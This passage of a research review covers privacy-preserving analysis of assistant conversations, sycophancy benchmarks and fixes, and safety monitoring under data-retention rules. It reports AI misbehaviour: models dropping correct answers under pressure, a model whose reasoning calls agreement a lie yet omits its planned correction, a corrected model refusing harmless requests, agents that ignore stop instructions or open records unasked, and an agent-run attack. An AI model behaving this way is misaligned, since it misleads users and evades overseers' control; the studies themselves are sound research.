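Gao and Yang trained a small model on the synthetic pairs and had GPT-4o compare its replies with the ones people preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the small model's reply.

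| Collection | Before training | Real data, no privacy | Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 2$ | Synthetic, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (questions) | 2.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic-HH (questions) | 12.1 | 38.7 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 11.6 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 72.2 |

The private synthetic data beat the real data, in large part because a stronger language model wrote the synthetic replies. When Gao and Yang used that model's replies with DP-SGD too, its score on OpenAssistant at $\varepsilon = 4$ rose from 6.1 to 9.5, compared with 11.9 for DPPrefSyn. The better replies therefore explain more than half of the gap between the two methods.

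The choice of model to write the replies can also reverse the result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.3 when a Qwen model wrote them and 42.3 when another Llama model did, compared with 45.8 for DP-SGD on the real data.

On Anthropic-HH, training on the synthetic data raised the score by 43 points, while removing the privacy protection raised it only 2.4 points above its level at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Either the method needs very little information from the private records, or those records contribute little to the improvement. To find out which, someone would have to run the same process with reward models trained on public ratings. A developer under a no-training rule can already do this.

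DPPrefSyn's privacy guarantee covers one rated record, so it weakens for a user who contributes many. Gao and Yang describe an earlier method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of a user's ratings together but not their prompts. Neither method protects everything a user types and rates.

### Summaries of how people use an assistant

A developer that only wants to know what goes wrong may not need to train on the conversations. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer the same questions about each. It adds up the yes-or-no answers and groups the longer ones by similarity. It then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts and has Claude describe the remaining groups. Staff using it for research see the totals and descriptions but not the conversations.

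For the fractions tutor, a good question would be "Did the tutor withdraw a correct answer after the pupil objected?" The number of yes answers would measure the failure directly, even in conversations that pupils enjoyed.

The total could still be badly wrong. If the tutor gives in during 0.1% of conversations, and Claude spots every case but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will report a rate of 1.1%, and about nine in ten of the flagged cases will be false. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch and recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable", since Claude will otherwise find a fault in every conversation. A tutoring company could test the question on conversations staged by teachers before using it on real ones.

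Clio's safeguards are practical filters without a formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* showed that an attacker who plants conversations can defeat several of them at once in a local copy of the system. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) argues that such an attack would be extremely difficult in practice, partly because the company waits until after a study to announce which dates it sampled. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from summaries the company was about to publish, and the team couldn't.

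*Urania* (2025), a system from Google, does have a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a private method, has a language model pick out keywords, and adds noise to the keyword counts. It then writes each summary from the released keywords alone, so a pupil's unusual story can't appear in it. The summaries are less detailed as a result, because keywords contain less information about a conversation than Claude's descriptions do.

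Google researchers used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). The published statistics had a combined privacy budget of at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. For someone with 50 conversations in the sample, the budget would be up to 2, which is still a useful guarantee.

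A budget this small works because the sample is large. If a developer used 0.04 on a single count with the simplest method, the noise would average 25 conversations. That hardly matters in a group of 5,000, but it would obscure a failure that happened ten times.

Newer systems are designed to get more detail from the same privacy budget. *SHIP* (2026) organises information into a structured table and tests how well the results answer questions about the original data. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) releases a private numerical summary and uses a language model only to put it into words. It also points out that, in a system like Urania, a user with several conversations can affect both the grouping and several of the later statistics.

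The evidence that these systems are useful comes mostly from consumer conversations. Anthropic's pilot covered people on its Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. For its coding agent, Anthropic used only conversations that people had agreed to let it use to improve its models. Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe a random worldwide sample of Gemini conversations but don't say whether it included school or workplace accounts.

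In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises to protect "customer confidentiality" but doesn't list the customers Clio covers. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's privacy policy doesn't apply to content the company processes for business customers, so those customers have to check their contracts to find out whether Clio covers them.

Businesses may also need a guarantee that covers all their conversations together. Suppose a chip maker's engineers have 5,000 conversations about the same unreleased product. A privacy budget of 0.04 for each conversation adds up to 200 for the company, so a private summary could still reveal the product. To protect the secret, the developer would have to treat all the company's conversations as one record.

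### A private result can still be a forbidden use

Differential privacy limits what other people can learn from a result, but many no-training rules forbid the company to use the conversations, whatever the result reveals. Training a model on the pupil's conversation with DP-SGD would break such a rule even if no one could learn anything about her from the model.

Supporters of the technical view can reply that very little has happened to the pupil. The model would have turned out nearly the same if she had never used the tutor, so it's hard to say what the company took from her. This reply is strong against the argument from memorisation but weaker against the arguments from consent and purpose. The company could say the same to every pupil, yet the model would be quite different if it had been trained on none of their conversations. Differential privacy hides each pupil's contribution but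 preserves what the model learns from all of them, which is what the company wants to sell.

Rules that exempt de-identified data are more permissive. Under FERPA, a school or company could reasonably cite a small privacy budget as evidence that nobody can identify a pupil from a set of totals. Under HIPAA, an expert could make the same argument about patients, if the hospital's contract lets the developer de-identify patient records. For Europe, Anthropic checks its published summaries against three tests in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board: whether someone could single out a person, link the data to other information about them, or infer something specific about them.

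But the exemption covers data that is already de-identified, and most of these methods start with data that isn't. DP-SGD trains on the original transcripts and protects only the finished model, so it would probably break California's new ban on training with identifiable data. Private synthesis has a similar problem, because it trains small reward models on the original records before it produces anything anonymous. Under the GDPR, making an anonymous summary is a use of personal data, so a developer working for a school still needs the school's instructions.

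The legal case for federated learning is strongest under FERPA, which mainly restricts what schools disclose. If a school trains the model on its own computers and sends out only updates that identify nobody, it arguably discloses no student records. But a contract that forbids the company to train on students' conversations would still forbid this training, even on the school's computers.

The September 2026 school standard rules out most of these methods because its training ban also covers de-identified and aggregated data. The table gives the more likely interpretation of the standard for each method.

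| Method | What the guarantee protects | Rules that exempt de-identified data | The school standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | One rating | Probably allowed if the rating arrives without the pupil's identity | Barred for training |
| DP-SGD | Usually one conversation | Barred unless someone de-identifies the conversations first | Barred |
| Federated learning | Nothing by itself; a pupil or a school if the system limits their contribution and adds noise | Arguable under FERPA; probably barred in California | Barred |
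| PrivDPO | One choice between replies | Barred unless someone de-identifies the text first | Barred |
| DPPrefSyn | One rated record | The synthetic data probably qualifies, but making it may need permission | Barred |
| Clio | No formal guarantee | Depends on how well the filters work | Allowed to run the school's service, but not to guide training |
| Urania | One conversation | Probably allowed, with permission to make the summary | Allowed to run the school's service, but not to guide training |

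The last two rows matter because a summary of conversations can influence training even when the conversations aren't used as training data. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of how it used Clio to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic looked at the topics of conversations, then hired people to write new examples on those topics and generated synthetic ones, without training on the conversations themselves. An ordinary ban on training with customer content might well allow this. The school standard probably wouldn't, because pupils' conversations would have guided the choice of examples.

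A developer could still use these methods to ask a district for a count instead of transcripts. It could count how often the tutor withdraws a correct answer, with a total privacy budget of 1 per pupil per year, and use the count when deciding what to fix. The district would have to agree to that use in its contract, but no one at the company would need to read what a child wrote.

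## Can sycophancy be found and corrected without real users?

A district may refuse to supply even that count, leaving the tutor's developer to find and fix the flattery using only invented conversations. Some researchers think sycophancy is now understood well enough to test for and train away with such conversations. Others think invented conversations capture only its simplest forms, such as dropping a right answer when a user objects, and miss what develops when people talk to an assistant at length about their own lives.

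### What the tests measure

Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and a model that resists one can still show another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three established benchmarks that measure different behaviours.

SycEval measures whether a model changes its answer under pushback. The model answers a maths or medical question, and then a simulated user objects four times, more forcefully each time. If the model abandons a right answer, as the fractions tutor did, SycEval counts this as "regressive" sycophancy. If the objections move it from a wrong answer to the right one, the change is "progressive" and not clearly a fault.

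A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user. The user describes their background and opinions on politics, philosophy or language technology, then asks the model to choose between two positions. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, but a model that tells people on opposite sides that each is right isn't giving either an independent view.

ELEPHANT measures, among other things, whether a model approves of bad conduct. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 of the posts, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so a model that takes the writer's side is probably flattering them. ELEPHANT also retells 1,591 other conflicts from the opposing person's point of view and checks whether the model absolves both people.

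### How current models do

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each model first answered a question with no hint of the user's opinion. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, using a fixed script. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the end, excluding conversations where they had agreed from the start.

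| What the user pushed | Models that gave in |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a common or clinical fact | 1.3% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes at least four clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice related to mental health | 77.0% |

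How often models gave in depended far more on the type of question than on the model, and hardly at all on the user's tactics. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. When two of the models reasoned as much as possible, their rates on these puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

These results support the view that artificial cases are enough. A model can easily check that 1/2 and 1/3 don't add up to 2/5, so a current AI tutor should rarely give in. The 77% is harder to interpret. Models are most agreeable about personal choices, which are also the hardest cases to benchmark because they have no correct answer and supporting someone's choice is often reasonable.

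Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, got much worse results with a more persistent simulated user. Another model played someone who was confidently mistaken and answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The target model failed if it ever asserted the user's false belief as a general truth.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
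|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include the 2–8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position at first. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 turns.

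Conversation length can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because the rates in *SPINE* are already high after five turns. Its questions take the false belief for granted instead of stating it, and one lapse at any point counts as failure. The simulated user also adapts, and when Tang and colleagues replaced it with prewritten arguments, models gave in substantially less often. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, more than any other tactic, whereas Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that scripted emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition.

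More reasoning may not prevent this kind of failure. When Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they still found the correct position there in 50–89% of the failures they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, and maintained this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. Its reasoning on that turn described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out.

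*SPINE* shows that short scripts miss many failures. But it found them without real users, so it also shows that invented conversations can be long and adaptive. It doesn't show how often the failures happen in practice, since few pupils will argue about a topic like traffic lights for 25 turns.

### Tutors that accept wrong answers

Kasneci and Kasneci built a benchmark around 360 misconceptions in six school and university subjects. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, each gave in about 14% of the time, but their rates varied with the kind of pressure. When the student cited notes or a teacher, as in the fractions conversation, GPT-5.2 gave in 16.8% of the time and Claude 15.3%. When the student begged not to be told they were wrong, GPT-5.2 gave in 18.1% of the time and Claude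 8.9%. Claude was more easily misled by advanced jargon that didn't apply to the problem (17.9%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2).

These rates are far above the 1.3% for simple facts. The models were older, and the test also counted replies that blurred the correction without quite endorsing the mistake. Such replies are hard to spot. GPT-5.2 served as one of two automatic judges and passed every GPT-5.2 reply that the final labels counted as sycophantic. A developer that used GPT-5.2 to score training replies would have rewarded sycophancy.

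Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned 10 of those verdicts. If the judges were wrong about the same proportion of the other replies they both passed, the true failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%, though 98 is a small sample.

In *Check My Work?* (2025), an earlier experiment, the small model GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15% more accurate when a student mentioned the right answer and less accurate by a similar amount when the student mentioned a wrong one. This suggests that students who don't understand the work would lose most from such a tutor, which misleads them but helps those who already understand.

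### Patients who press for the wrong treatment

Medical researchers have built similar tests, but the tests don't all measure the same thing. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) describes 1.2 million trials, each with a medical question and a false claim that physicians had checked. In some trials, the user makes the claim in the opening question, and a wrong answer that matches it counts as sycophantic. A model could fail this way just because it lacks the medical knowledge. In other trials, the model answers before the user makes the claim, and the trial counts only if that first answer is correct.

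*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) uses the second approach for diagnoses. If $y^*$ is the correct diagnosis and $\hat y_t$ is the model's diagnosis after $t$ rounds of pressure, the model fails when:

$$\hat y_0 = y^* \quad\text{and}\quad \hat y_t \neq y^* \ \text{ for some } t \ge 1$$

This rules out cases where the model didn't know the right diagnosis at the start. But it also counts cases where the model switches to a third diagnosis the user never suggested, which may reflect confusion more than flattery.

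Other tests have no single right answer for the model to abandon. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulates emergency patients who press for care that guidelines advise against. It covers 1,875 encounters, according to *MedPRESS* (2026), which also tests pressure from patients. A patient is entitled to ask for a scan, and a good doctor may spend some time on the request before refusing. *When helpfulness backfires* deals with something closer to obedience, where a model puts too much weight on being helpful and complies with a request that leads it to produce false medical information. A hospital would need to test for all of these, because a model that never changes a diagnosis could still write whatever a mistaken clinician tells it to.

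### Whether people prefer to be flattered

People often like sycophantic assistants. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that participants rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more honest, although it could make their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

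Naveed and Fain (2026) complicate this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used instructions to make one "objective" and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and left a fourth version unchanged. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the unchanged one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email.

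Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the unchanged one, which already agreed with users' opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. So a developer may gain little approval by adding flattery to a current model, but may lose some by removing it. The quality of participants' finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

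The participants never saw the factual questions, so the study doesn't show that people prefer an assistant they know to be wrong. They may have disliked the objective version's manner, which a developer could soften without making the assistant less accurate. A developer could test whether that was the reason without using its customers' conversations, by recruiting paid volunteers as Naveed and Fain did.

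### Where sycophancy comes from

If users' approval were the main cause of sycophancy, a rule against training on users' conversations would remove much of the problem by itself. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran SycEval, the opinion test and ELEPHANT on every copy.

The models were already sycophantic after training on example conversations alone, before preference training. Their sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example conversations also included the most sycophantic datasets the researchers found.

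These findings suggest that a developer can train a sycophantic model without using customers' conversations, and that much of the cause lies in training material the developer is free to inspect and change. They don't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a cause of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because the models studied here learned preferences from fixed, public datasets.

### Correcting a model with invented examples

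A developer can write conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer, and train the model to prefer replies that stick to that answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using direct preference optimisation on examples built from each model's own answers.

Llama-3.1-8B originally gave in about 70% of the time, and that rate fell by 26 to 42 percentage points across four sets of questions. The rate also fell in the other Llama model and in Gemma, but it rose on all four sets in Qwen3-8B, which had originally given in only 17% of the time. The same invented examples can make one model less sycophantic and another more so, so a developer has to test each model separately.

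A developer can also change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without retraining it. Take $N$ questions, each with an answer $c_i^{+}$ that agrees with the user and an answer $c_i^{-}$ that doesn't. If $h$ is the model's activations at a chosen layer, the average difference gives a direction associated with agreeing:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i, c_i^{+}) - h(x_i, c_i^{-})\big]$$

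In a method called activation steering, subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model writes should make it less agreeable, and adding one should make it more so. Yang, Zehr and colleagues built such directions from 450 opinion questions and could both increase and decrease agreeableness in all three of their models. The questions were invented, so this method needs no user data either.

### Corrections found by AI agents

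AI agents can now search for corrections themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy on tests targeting it. The most thorough study is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

Chen and colleagues had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on one failure at a time, including sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores. It could keep trying for up to two days. The agents couldn't use benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers, so they worked from templates, public datasets and the small model's own output.

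For sycophancy, the small model was Qwen3.5-2B and the agents tried to improve three scores. One measured whether it kept a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one, another whether its feedback on a piece of work changed with the user's feelings about it, and the third whether it sided with people who had behaved badly. For each, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

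$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

They combined the three with a geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 c_3)^{1/3}$, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve.

The best method scored 26.4%. It closed 67.7% of the gap on feedback and 33.3% on bad conduct, which implies only about 8% on keeping a right answer. This last measure is the closest to the fractions case, so most of the tutor's problem would have remained, at least in a model this small.

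The winning method combined steering with self-distillation. In a typical version of self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a plain question, while the model being trained sees the same question with the user's pressure added. Training moves the model's answers towards the copy's. The tutor would learn to answer the pupil as if she had never mentioned her notes. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method does nearly the opposite, because its copy sees the user's objection in advance.

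The choice of training method mattered more than the examples. When the agents could write any examples they liked but had to use ordinary fine-tuning, their best score was 4.5%. Adding self-distillation raised it to 18.7%, and allowing every method, including steering, raised it to 26.4%. These figures come from single runs on one model, but they suggest that a few thousand well-written examples may not be enough.

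### Whether the gains carried over

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each of the ten failures from the agents. The one for sycophancy tested whether a model went along with a false assumption over several turns. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to larger models. The methods also did better in almost all of the automated audits, in which another model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns.

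Success on the visible tests didn't always carry over to other tests. In another run, agents restricted to unusual ideas found a method for reducing sycophancy that scored higher on the three visible tests than the best method found without that restriction, but in the audits it was barely better than no training. When agents working on a different failure could see only one benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it but only 2.0% on one related benchmark, and they widened the gap on another by 11.9%.

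Corrections made using artificial cases can therefore work in new artificial settings, provided the developer tests them on enough different ones. But Chen and colleagues didn't test their corrections past the fifth turn, and in *SPINE* most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures came later than that. They also say that their agents have no target when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, which gives considerable support to the view that artificial cases miss things.

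The approach also worked on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples made from templates and public data. On an audit covering all ten failures, the trained model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

### When a corrected model becomes stubborn

Ma and colleagues also checked whether training a model not to give in makes it stubborn. They measured how often a model drops a right answer when the user merely objects, and how often it fixes a wrong answer when given good evidence.

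Training models not to give in to users often made them less likely to accept corrections. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B became 33 percentage points less likely to give in, but about 50 points less likely to accept a correction. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training improved both behaviours. Training for both goals together improved both in 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Giving in and accepting corrections seem to use many of the same parts of the network, and steering a model away from one tends to steer it away from the other.

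The harm this does to a tutor depends on how often protesting pupils are right. Let $q$ be that share, $Y$ the rate at which the tutor gives in to pupils who are wrong, and $U$ the rate at which it accepts corrections from pupils who are right. The share of protests it handles badly is:

$$(1-q)\,Y + q\,(1-U)$$

Suppose a correction cuts $Y$ from 20% to 5% but also cuts $U$ from 80% to 40%. Before the correction, the tutor handles 20% of protests badly, whatever $q$ is. After it, the tutor handles 10.5% badly if one in ten protesting pupils is right, but 32.5% if half are. The correction helps only if $q$ is below about 27%, so the developer would need a teacher to estimate $q$ or a school to count how often protesting pupils are right.

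Chen and colleagues found a related side effect when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model against ten failures at once. The best method that passed all their checks closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another closed 64.5%, but they rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Scores for following instructions also fell after all ten accepted corrections for the small models, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

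### A test in real classrooms

None of these studies tested a correction on pupils' own conversations, and such a test would settle much of the dispute. Researchers could correct a tutor using only invented examples and publish a prediction of how much less often it will give in. They could then replay conversations from consenting families up to the point where the pupil protests, and have the old and new versions each write the next reply. Teachers would mark the replies without knowing which version wrote them, and would include cases where the pupil was right.

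If the old tutor gives in to 14% of protests and the new one to 7%, the researchers would need about 300 protests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one conversation in 100 contains a protest, they would need about 30,000 conversations per version. The September 2026 school standard bars companies from benchmarking on the conversations it covers, so the researchers would probably have to recruit families separately.

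If the improvement matched the prediction, a developer could reasonably rely on invented cases for this kind of failure. If the new tutor passed the artificial tests but gave in to real pupils as often as before, or if the teachers kept finding kinds of flattery that no benchmark included, the critics would be right. The researchers should also assign consenting classes to one version or the other for a term, then test the pupils without the tutor's help, because a firmer tutor might teach fractions better or might discourage children from asking questions.

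Personal conversations need a different test. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research in which context from earlier interactions often made models more sycophantic, but their own test conversations were short and had no such context. Researchers could take long histories donated by adults and have a model answer a late message twice, once with the earlier months attached and once without. If the model flatters people much more when it has the history, short invented tests are missing the form of sycophancy that critics worry about most. Developers could then try to create such histories artificially and check them against the donated ones.

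## Can safety monitoring be kept apart from training?

A developer can promise never to train on a customer's conversations but still require storing them. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of conversations with its strongest models so that its software could look for dangerous use. Some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing, and many of them objected. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a system meant to let software monitor conversations for danger without staff reading them or models being trained on them.

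### Why providers want more than one request

A safety classifier can check each request as it arrives and then discard it. That works when a single message is plainly dangerous, but some misuse consists of messages that each look ordinary. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

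An agent can also cause trouble when its user means no harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. To detect this, the monitor needs both the instruction and the agent's later actions.

Looking at requests together can help a great deal. Let $\lambda_i$ be how many times as likely request $i$ is to come from someone misusing the assistant as from an ordinary user. If the requests are independent:

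$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n$$

Suppose one account in 100,000 is misusing the assistant, and one account sends requests that a misuser is twice as likely to send as an ordinary user. After one such request, the chance of misuse is about 1 in 50,000, which is far too low to act on. After 20, it is about 91%. This calculation treats the requests as independent, which they rarely are, so the actual increase would be smaller.

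In principle, the developer could keep the running total of scores and delete the text, but it then couldn't rescore an earlier request when a later one changes its meaning. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

### What zero data retention covers

Several exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) concern safety. Anthropic does not store prompts or replies from customers with ZDR agreements, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of 4 December 2026, the company may also keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it.

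ZDR also covers only some products. Anthropic's older form of it applies to the API but not to ordinary chats in Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, nor to features that need storage, such as uploaded files. A hospital's programmers could therefore have ZDR while its nurses, using the chat app, don't. Hospitals may not need ZDR, because Anthropic offers them a separate arrangement, which it recommends for health data, that protects stored patient information instead of deleting it at once.

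By default, OpenAI keeps API conversations for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers need its approval for zero data retention (ZDR). Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for human review. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. OpenAI reserves the most intrusive version, in which its staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag, for investigating or preventing severe risks.

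### The dispute of 2026

By early April, before it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The new rule took effect on 9 June and applied to both models on every platform that offers them. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added in November.

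Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each viewing is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes all other conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave the rule's purpose as "trust and safety". The current version refers to "our safety work", which could also describe research into how models behave. This may only be a change of style, and Anthropic still promises not to train on the data without permission. But supporters of a complete ban worry about this kind of drift, and a customer could reasonably ask for a definition of "safety work".

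Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally accepted the reason for the rule, but that it caused difficulties for many in regulated industries. A bank that lets another company store its data has to tell its own customers and change its contracts. Some businesses handle privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read. By Anthropic's own account, customers objected less to monitoring than to having outsiders store and read their material.

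OpenAI took advantage of this on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it could safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. Its new system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), would look for patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI staff. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the move "an immediate competitive wedge". *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September.

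Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. A company that sells an AI tutor to schools isn't using the model internally, so it would have needed separate terms.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described Anthropic as backing away from its rule. The Stack reported more precisely that customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, but could now store it themselves. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that EFS opened as a public beta in late November. Customers who don't use EFS and have no other agreement are still subject to the 30-day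 rule.

### Who holds the data and who gets the warning

Eight members of a security group for large American banks helped Anthropic design EFS. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the group's president, Scott DePasquale, says they worked out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. The table compares the arrangements on roughly those questions, as of early December 2026.

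| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who holds the keys | What automated systems see | Who gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older ZDR | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | Nothing stored to encrypt | Each request as it arrives | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Up to 30 days of conversations | Anthropic, where it runs the service |
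| EFS | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | A rolling window of conversations | The customer |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer | Related conversations | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | The customer, under the August design | Related conversations | As above |

EFS lets customers choose its three parts separately: their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the checks.

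A customer that holds the keys can stop anyone from opening its stored conversations. But the monitoring software has to read the text, so the customer must give it access, and the provider decides what it looks for. The keys therefore protect the customer more from the provider's staff than from its software. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so customers can't use the announcements to judge how much safety they gain or lose.

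Customers should also ask about flagged conversations. Anthropic's two-year exception is in a section titled "Retention regardless of arrangement", which doesn't exempt EFS. The company's announcement, by contrast, says that flags go to the customer and that Anthropic staff don't need to review anything.

### What the developer no longer learns

Sending the warning to the customer can stop the harm quickly. Suppose a hospital's AI agent starts opening patient records that nobody asked it to open. The hospital's security team gets an alert, finds the agent and cuts off its access without showing any records to outsiders.

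The developer may not find out that its model did this. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same agent and it makes this mistake 100 times a month across all of them, at random. In any month, a given hospital has a 61% chance of seeing no cases, a 30% chance of seeing one and a 9% chance of seeing more. Most hospitals that saw the mistake would see it only once and could easily dismiss it as a fluke. A developer that saw all 100 cases would know it had a defective model.

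OpenAI's design preserves some of this information, because the company receives the category and severity of each alert. It could notice that alerts in one category had tripled after an update, but not whether the users or the model had caused the increase, because a dishonest employee and an overreaching agent might produce the same alert. The evidence that would distinguish the two cases is in the conversation, which only the customer can read.

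Customers can choose to share that evidence, and OpenAI suggests doing so to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or support an abuse investigation. Customers have the strongest reason to share it when they think an alert was wrong, so OpenAI may hear more about its monitor's false alarms than about its models' real faults. Gogia observes that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank has staff for that work, but a small school district probably doesn't.

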